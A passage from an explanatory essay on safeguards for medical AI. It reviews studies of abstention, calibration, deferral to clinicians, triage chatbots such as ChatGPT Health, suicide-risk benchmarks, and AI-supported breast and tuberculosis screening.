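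That 80% is an average over patients and over the different samples of past patients the hospital could have used. If 90 of 100 new patients have pneumonia and ten have a clot, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 78 of the pneumonia patients and only two of those with clots, and the guarantee would still hold. The same could happen to a small ethnic group. A hospital can work out a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, but this takes enough past cases of each, which hospitals seldom have for rare diseases.

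The guarantee is also an average across sets of every size. The system acts only on sets with a single answer, and these may be right less than 80% of the time. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, the guarantee no longer holds, because the symmetry it depends on fails.

### When abstaining makes things worse

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested whether abstention helps in intensive care. Their models predicted which of 25 conditions a patient had, using hospital records, a chest X-ray or both. The main score was the chance that a model ranks a patient with a condition above a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then withheld the most uncertain predictions at a range of thresholds and averaged the score on the remaining predictions.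 The score fell for all five standard models, when it should have risen. For MedFuse, the best of the five, it fell from 0.739 to 0.705.

The models were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about less common conditions. MedFuse's calibration error was only about 2 points overall, but about 49 points among patients who had the condition. For one group of upper respiratory diseases, the error was 0.7 points overall and 92 points among patients who had them.

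This is partly arithmetic, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives low probabilities to people with a rare disease if it cannot distinguish them from everyone else, as the 3% glaucoma model does. The averages also include extreme thresholds, where very few patients with the condition may remain and the score falls sharply, although Lechuga López and colleagues often saw no improvement at moderate thresholds either. Whatever the cause, the safeguard fails in much the same way. If the model gives a patient who has the disease an 8% probability of having it, its confidence in "no disease" is 92%, and a 90% threshold lets the wrong answer through.

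Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. A standard correction that rescales the probabilities left MedFuse's score at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. It also more than doubled the overall calibration error. These results all come from one intensive-care dataset, so results on other tasks may be better.

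Those test patients resembled the ones in the training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) examined unfamiliar inputs. The study used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and added blur or random noise to some of the test images to make them unfamiliar. It compared five ways of estimating uncertainty with two versions of learned deferral, in which a model learns to hand a case over as one of its possible answers.

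On ordinary images, three of the five uncertainty estimates worked as intended, with accuracy on the remaining images rising as the system handed over more. With Monte Carlo dropout, a widely used method that switches off parts of the network at random and measures how much the answers vary, accuracy fell steadily. The two learned-deferral models picked out real errors at first, but one got worse once it was handing over about 15% of images and the other at about 40%. One had learned to hand over mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

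Noise caused more problems than blur. Only two of the uncertainty estimates still worked properly on noisy images, and one of these, from a Bayesian neural network, gave values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. That network also missed 61% of the glaucoma images before any handover. The best performer overall, SWAG, which samples many slightly different versions of the network, missed about 30%.

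Wundram and Baumgartner then tried photographs from a camera not represented in the training data. Every model classified them so badly that testing the handover would have been meaningless. Clinics buy new cameras, and nothing in these results suggests that the software would detect the change.

### Language models and abstention

A language model that writes its diagnosis as text assigns a probability to each next word rather than to the diagnosis itself. Tang and Chen review recent tests of medical models and conclude that the models' reported certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right, whether researchers ask for it in words or calculate it from the word probabilities. Citing 2026 tests by Machcha and colleagues and by Cocchieri and colleagues, they describe abstention, or declining to answer, as almost unrelated to accuracy. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a more accurate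 model will be better at abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Tang and Chen attribute the problem partly to training models to follow instructions and give answers people like, because this raises confidence along with accuracy.

Their own model assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer. Compared with a text-writing model built on the same base, it cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten. It was about as accurate on most tasks, though worse at counting blood cells. The new model also received more detailed training signals, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement, and the test sets had at most 200 images each. Still, the result suggests that some of the overconfidence can be fixed where the possible answers are known in advance, which they are not in a crisis conversation.

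### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, advises the public on how urgently to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe a test they began two days later. They wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as blood tests, to make 60 scenarios. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and collected 960 responses in total. Three physicians had already decided how urgent each case was.

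ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It did not under-triage textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis in any of 128 responses. Similarly, in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies, including stroke and sepsis, to the emergency department.

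The test also covered the banner linking to the 988 crisis line that ChatGPT displays when a message suggests a risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried seven cases of suicidal thinking, each with and without medical findings, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 versions. For a patient who wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. In the three cases where the patient had thought of a method, only one of six versions produced the banner, making it less reliable for these patients than for those who had not thought of one. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical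 risk".

Normal blood results do not predict whether someone will take an overdose. They may have made the message look like a routine medical question, although testing could not show how the trigger worked. A missing banner did not always mean bad advice. The system still told the patient with the normal results to see a doctor within 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But without the banner, a person in crisis could have left the conversation without a number to call.

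### Criticism and later models

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. The instructions required the answer to be one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions.

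They gave the plain versions of the 60 scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses to the four emergency scenarios. When the team rewrote the messages as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21%. All the free-text failures were recommendations to see a doctor soon, and many included advice to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two of the six models also acted as judges and converted the free-text advice into a single letter. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and not the conditions attached to it.

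Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. The safeguard requires something close to this behavior, which the original test forbade. A physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies.

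Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The crisis banner is a feature of OpenAI's product, not of the models they tested, so their criticism does not apply to the banner finding. That finding rests on only seven invented cases over three days, but a difference between 16 out of 16 and none out of 16 is hard to attribute to chance.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, Pulse Today reported. In June, OpenAI said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations, according to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In July, OpenAI announced a dedicated space for medical records, according to *ChatGPT now has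 a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (CBS News, 2026). People who use it may well mention suicidal thoughts in a conversation that also contains normal test results, the combination that made the banner disappear. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test updated versions.

### Noticing a crisis and asking about it

VERA-MH is a public benchmark for how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, compared these grades with clinicians' ratings of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They recorded a failure to notice possible risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but a failure to ask whether the person was having suicidal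 thoughts or was unsafe in 53.3%. In 15.2%, they recorded a failure to name a 24-hour crisis service.

These chatbots therefore seldom failed to notice the danger, and their usual mistake was to carry on without asking about it. As the crisis service example showed, the answer to a question can raise the estimated risk from a few percent to a level that justifies sending help. A company that measured only how well its chatbot detects distress would miss the larger problem of failing to ask.

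Clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the main AI grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The four graders that Bentley and colleagues tried caught 77% to 85% of the failings that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially harmful. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, a mental health care provider with an interest in the result. The company advertises that its own AI scored 76 on the benchmark and later 82. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in *VERA-MH*, which will need its own comparison with clinicians.

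Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 single messages from public datasets. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, whose rate on messages about self-harm was 17.5%. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly. One of the five models also rated the replies. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four.

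People also disagree about which messages describe a crisis. When four experts sorted 206 messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, their average agreement was only 0.55 on a similar scale. If one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. Asking the person what they meant might remove this uncertainty, but more training cannot, because the experts do not agree on an answer for the model to learn.

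### Errors that never trigger a stop

The second premise is hardest to defend when a system is confidently wrong, because the system does not stop and pass the case to a person. A stricter confidence threshold reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. With a threshold of 95%, the epilepsy system gave an answer for only 14% of visits in the first group of Ugandan patients, and it still disagreed with the physician on 3% of those.

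Running the system again does not reveal a mistake that it makes every time. The patient who had thought about taking pills and had normal blood results got no banner in any of 16 attempts, so a check for disagreement between attempts would have found none.

A second model may not help either. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues presented the asthma case in a patient's words, without test results, none of the 12 free-text answers from the six models recommended going straight to an emergency department. Models from three companies made the same mistake if the physicians who wrote the test were right, but no mistake if the physician who checked the answers was right. The models' agreement is not enough to determine who was right.

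Catching a confident error requires a check that does not depend on the system's confidence. A crisis service can have a counsellor question anyone who mentions a method of suicide, whatever the risk score. A patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician, as the Utah prescription pilot allows. Physicians can also check a random sample of answers sent without review, as they are to do in that pilot's last phase. If 1% of 10,000 such answers are wrong, a 5% sample will contain about five of the 100 errors. The sample gives the operator a rough estimate of how often the system is confidently wrong, but physicians check it only after the answers have gone out, and it misses about 95 of the errors.

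## What to make of conflicting signals

A second opinion can expose an error that a system makes with high confidence. Suppose a program puts the chance of pneumonia at 97%, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray is just as sure that the lungs are clear. One of them must be wrong, but a check for low confidence would flag neither answer. If the program instead puts the chance at 55% and the radiologist hesitantly agrees, a check for disagreement would miss their uncertainty. A system therefore needs separate triggers for low confidence and disagreement.

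### Four kinds of conflict

When a model and a clinician disagree, they have often worked from different information. The clinician has met the patient, while the model has only the notes or the scan. Software can detect a disagreement between two models immediately and with almost no effort, but the models may have been trained on largely the same data.

A record can also conflict with what someone finds today, and both may be accurate. In the Utah prescription pilot, a patient's bottle may show one dose and the prescription network a newer one. The label was right when the pharmacy printed it, but the reviewer has to find out which dose is current. A person's account of themselves can also conflict with a risk score, which is an estimate based on what happened to other people.

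### When agreement is reassuring

Disagreement between two sources is a useful trigger for further review only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a program each get 10 of every 100 scans wrong, and the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer". If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 10% of 10% of the scans, or about one in 100. The program's other nine errors show up as disagreements. The two agree on about 82 scans and are right on 81 of them.

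Now suppose the same scans are hard for both, and both are wrong on the same six. Disagreement then exposes only four of the program's ten errors. The two agree on 92 scans, including those six, so an agreed answer is wrong 6.5% of the time, compared with 10% for either alone.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators would count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were. In an invented example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject any model whose overlap is more than 1.2 times the independent rate. That seems too strict,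 since disagreement would still expose 80% of the model's errors in their example. It would also be hard to apply, because they calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

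The medical evidence is thinner. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were right 91.3% of the time in one dataset and 77.6% in another. Both models are now old, but in the second dataset, a clinic that treated their agreement as proof would have accepted a wrong diagnosis more than one time in five. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems and a group of physicians diagnosed the same 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems were wrong, and in seven of those, every physician who answered was wrong too. The systems disagreed on 72 cases, so referring every disagreement for review would have meant reviewing nearly half of the cases.

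Two sources can also lose their independence if one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. Agreement is better evidence if each commits to an answer before seeing the other's.

### Breast screening

Since long before AI, many breast screening programmes have had two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, the decision on whether to recall the woman for more tests goes to a third reader or a meeting.

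In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read scans that AI software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

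Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. The results are also compatible with no difference, so the trial has not shown that AI prevents interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

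In MASAI, the software scores each scan before any radiologist looks at it, so the score is not itself a conflict trigger. The score determines which scans two radiologists will read, and so where they could disagree. If a cancer gets a low score and the only radiologist misses it, no conflict arises and the woman goes home undiagnosed. Many such cases would later appear as interval cancers, so the trial's final result is reassuring about the low-scoring scans.

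The German PRAIM study used disagreement between radiologist and software to trigger a second look. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), some of them from Vara, which makes the software, describe its use at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist read one of the most suspicious scans as normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a view, which limits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence.

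The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their reading for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 155 of all the scans in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist may have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

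In PRAIM, radiologists detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. Those figures depend on a large statistical adjustment, before which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for scans already tagged as normal. More than half of the adjusted increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer that may never spread. The evidence for PRAIM's alert is therefore weaker than that for MASAI's scoring rule, even though PRAIM was four times as large.

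PRAIM did not measure the total reduction in workload, but radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, 30 on an untagged one and 99 on one with an alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the normal-tagged scans unread would cut reading by 57% and keep detection about 17% above that of the control group. Leaving them unread would also have missed the 20 cancers in those scans.

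### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who train for about four years, see most patients. Its tool AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the record each time a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the tool found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the plan unchanged. The tool has access only to what the clinician has written, so it is less independent than a second radiologist who examines the same scan.

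Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Outside physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which group each visit came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

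The alerts had little effect by themselves. In the first month, clinicians who saw them left almost as many red alerts unresolved as a comparison group whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. After Penda coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, their share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

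A green tick was weak evidence that the treatment was right. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red and in 34% of those where it was green. These percentages are rough, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

In a later randomised trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. It also reported that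 treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72%. Clinicians had no extra incentives to act on the alerts this time, which may help to explain the lack of a clear benefit. But making the advice compulsory would be risky, because the experts judged 4% of it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

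### Settling a disagreement

When two readers disagree about a scan, the people who settle the dispute can reject many correct warnings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old scans from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated, making the final decision on disputed scans and, at one centre, on every scan that either reader had flagged. Follow-up records showed which women later developed cancer. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between routine screenings), but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. The final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women, about the same as the 7.6 for two human readers.

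The arbitrators had some reason to dismiss the AI. They overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and the location of the cancer was on record for 84 of them. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84 and only the right place in 24. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier scans, and the arbitrators said these had changed their decision in two-thirds of those cases. A reader who sees the same shadow on a scan from three years ago may reasonably take it as harmless, but for some of these women the earlier scan was misleading.

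Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same software on scans from 115,973 women. A human reader with the AI detected 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and missed 40 that the two humans found. The AI and the radiologists therefore make different mistakes, but the arbitration results suggest that much of this advantage disappears when people settle the disagreements. Arbitration also takes time, and Warren and colleagues found that the AI more than doubled the number of arbitrations at the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Total reading time there still fell by an estimated 36% because the AI replaced so many ordinary readings.

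Another rule is to take the more cautious option whenever two sources disagree. If the London centres had recalled every woman whom either the first reader or the AI flagged, they would have recalled up to 117 more of the 723 women with current or later cancers, along with about 3,900 more healthy women. That is 33 needless recalls for each extra woman with cancer, and some of those cancers would have been too small for further tests to find. The more cautious option is also not always clear. Sending the police to a suicidal person could do harm, even though it looks cautious.

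The best way to settle a conflict is to get more evidence, if a better test exists and the patient can wait for it. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency physicians in Turkey to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's markings. On X-rays with a subtle collapse, the physicians answered 339 times that there was none. After seeing the AI's mark, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those cases. The scan would show whether the lung had collapsed, so the physician would not have to decide whether to trust the AI. But every AI marking in the study was correct, so the results do not show how many needless scans incorrect markings would cause. Nearly a third of the physicians' paired answers were inconsistent, partly because the survey offered no clear way to say that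 the AI had prompted the scan.

Asking the patient takes little time or money, but it can resolve a conflict only if the patient knows something that isn't in the other sources. If the dose on the bottle differs from the one in the prescription network, the patient may know that a doctor changed it last week. Asking would not help settle whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, because the patient has no way to know.

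### When someone says they are safe

It is hardest to rely on a person's own answer when a classifier has flagged them as at risk of suicide and they say they are safe. The flag is evidence that their words resemble those of people whom others judged to be in danger, but a song lyric or a message about a friend might produce the same flag. The person knows far more about their own intentions than the flag can show, but their answer shows only what they are willing to say at that moment. They may fear that an honest answer will bring the police, or they may mean what they say and feel differently three hours later.

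The flag and the person's answer may not contradict each other. In the earlier crisis service example, only 3.5% of flagged people were at imminent risk, so nearly everyone who said they were safe would have been telling the truth. Of the 453 people whose answers sounded safe, about four were in danger. That is 0.8%, four times the average for the service. A follow-up message the next morning is probably worthwhile at that risk, but it is far below the 4.8% threshold for sending an ambulance without the person's agreement.

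Now suppose the person had written that they had just swallowed a bottle of pills, and that 60% of people who write this are in real danger. If the person then says they are safe, and the answer is as reliable as before, the risk falls to 25%, still five times the threshold. The same reassurance can therefore be enough to bring the risk below the threshold in one conversation but not in another. Whether anyone may override the person's refusal of help is a separate question that depends on more than the probability.

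This arithmetic treats the flag and the answer as separate evidence, which they may not be. With Crisis Text Line's old keyword search, a texter who denied being suicidal could trigger the flag with the denial itself. A counsellor who saw the flag but not what had triggered it might have taken it as a reason to doubt the denial.

When the software flags someone who says they are safe, it is better to ask about whatever caused the conflict than to always follow the flag or always accept the person's answer. There would be no point in asking if the service always followed the flag, and people who learned this would have little reason to answer honestly. But a service that always accepted the answer would stop checking on the four people in danger who had sounded safe. If someone has written that they gave their dog away, the counsellor can ask who has the dog and why. The person might be moving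 to a flat that doesn't allow pets, or they might be unable to explain it. The counsellor can ask that question only if the software shows them the message about the dog as well as the risk score.

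## Handing a case to a human

The argument's third premise was that whoever receives a case judges it, and judges it better than the system would have. Researchers can test whether the person judges better by comparing the person and the system on the cases the system hands over. Their overall records are a poor substitute, because a radiologist who outperforms a program across a year's scans may do no better on the few dozen that were hardest for the program, since those scans are often hard for everyone.

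A system that abstains has to estimate only its own chance of error, but to defer well it also has to estimate how likely the recipient is to be wrong. Escalation sends a case to someone who has more authority or can respond faster, usually because of danger, and it may involve no doubt. For example, a nurse who finds a patient without a pulse calls the resuscitation team because she is certain the patient needs it.

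### The deferral rule

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose between answering and handing the case to a human. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), an early formal treatment, showed how to train such a system from samples of an expert's decisions.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the objective in a general form. If the system answers, it pays for its own error. If it defers, it pays for the expert's error plus a cost c, which covers the expert's time and can include the delay. Let r be 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers. The system then tries to minimise the average, over all cases, of

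(1 − r) × (model's error) + r × (expert's error + c).

Each case adds its own term to this average, so the system does best by choosing the cheaper option every time. Count an error as 1, and let m be the model's chance of being wrong about a case and e the expert's. Answering costs m on average and deferring costs e + c, so the rule is

defer when e + c < m.

Chow's rule for abstention has the same form, but with a fixed penalty d in place of e + c, so it treats every handover as equally worthwhile, whoever receives the case.

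Suppose that c is 5%, so that twenty reviews are as bad as one error. A program has a 40% chance of misreading a blurred X-ray, and the radiologist on duty has a 38% chance. Adding c to the radiologist's error rate gives 43%, so the program should keep the case. The program also has a 40% chance of misreading a child's X-ray, but the radiologist has seen thousands of children and is wrong only 10% of the time, so the program should defer. A confidence threshold would treat the two X-rays alike. It would probably also leave a third X-ray to the program, which is 88% confident in its reading. A radiologist with a 2% error rate should read that X-ray, because 2% plus c is less than the program's 12% chance of error.

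A model should therefore keep a case it is unsure about if the expert would do worse. But the rule compares only two options, keeping the case or handing it to the expert. The blurred X-ray carries a 40% chance of error, so the patient probably needs a repeat X-ray or another test, which a designer can add to the rule as a third option with its own penalty.

Estimating e is difficult because it requires past cases in which both the expert's decision and the truth are known. A breast clinic eventually learns which women had cancer, but a crisis service seldom finds out whether an ambulance was needed, so it has little data for estimating how often its counsellors are wrong.

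### CoDoC

Google tested deferral on breast and tuberculosis screening records in a project called CoDoC, published as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC as an add-on to diagnostic software that a hospital cannot alter. CoDoC receives the software's score rather than the scan. The score runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), and CoDoC either accepts the software's answer or sends the scan to the usual human readers.

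According to Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, training CoDoC requires three facts about each past case: the software's score, the clinician's reading and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC uses these to estimate how often the software and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinician in the range of scores where clinicians do better. Because few patients with cancer have any one score, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.

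The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The usual procedure, with two readers and arbitration, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. At one setting, CoDoC kept sensitivity about the same and raised specificity to 96.9%, while the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though their specificities imply nearer 20%. At another setting, sensitivity rose to 71.0% and specificity fell by one percentage point. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it handed over more of the scans of women over 70, for whom the software gave many more false alarms than the readers did.

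The tuberculosis results are more informative about the third premise. Radiologists and five commercial programs read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. All five programs were more accurate overall than the radiologists. For three of them, handing a quarter to a third of the X-rays to the radiologists still improved specificity, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, with about the same sensitivity. It can therefore be right to hand particular cases to a reader who is less accurate on average.

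Handing cases to radiologists did not improve the results of the two best programs. To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test answers and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. A rule that used other information, such as the patient's history, might have done better, but no rule based on those two programs' confidence could have picked out a useful set of X-rays for the radiologists.

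All of these results come from old records and hypothetical workflows. The radiologists had read the scans without any deferral system. A radiologist who received only the scans CoDoC deferred would see a different mix of cases, probably with a higher share of cancers, and might read them differently.

### Deferral with guidance

A hospital can also hand over a case together with the software's opinion. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, compared this with ordinary deferral on 324 chest X-rays. Radiologists had read these X-rays with and without help from AI, estimating the probability of many conditions, and the study used the 14 that the AI also assessed.

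The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate, and radiologists with AI guidance were 92.3% accurate. Classic deferral, in which the system either answers or passes the case to an unaided radiologist, was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. When Sun and colleagues added a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's reading, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38.2% of cases.

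| Dataset | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI | Classic deferral | Deferral with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (the 324 X-rays) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The team simulated the guidance in the two larger datasets because nobody had recorded how the radiologists would read with AI help. It generated those readings by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a chosen rate for each condition. The 324 X-rays have real readings, but different combinations of radiologists had read different images, and the team pooled the readings as if they came from a single expert. Pooling removes the differences between individual readers, which a hospital would have to deal with.

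The jump from 92.0% to 97.5% is also hard to explain. The added option was only slightly more accurate than the other two, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-choice system may have learned accidental patterns from a small dataset. Their three-choice system still reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the condition, without the X-ray or the AI's confidence. It could do this by learning which reader to choose for each condition, such as a fractured rib or an enlarged heart. If the result holds up, a hospital might get much of the benefit from a fixed list of which reader handles each condition. That would give little support to a safeguard that depends on how uncertain the software is about an individual patient.

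Where several experts are available, the system has to choose among them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible answers for each case. If the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, the system checks how well each expert has told those two apart in the past and sends the case to the best one, even if someone else has a better overall record. The method needed as little as 8.7% of the expert-labelled examples that learning to defer used, and a clinic can add or remove an expert without retraining. The medical test used photographs of skin lesions and nine simulated experts, so it shows only that the selection works in simulation.

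### When the AI takes the history

A designer can also specify in advance which decisions a person must make, so the handover does not depend on a score. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) did this with AMIE, Google's language-model system for medical conversations, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their "guardrailed" version asks the patient about symptoms and history by text but may not offer a diagnosis or advise on treatment. A second program checks every message and rewrites any that breaks this rule. The AI then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

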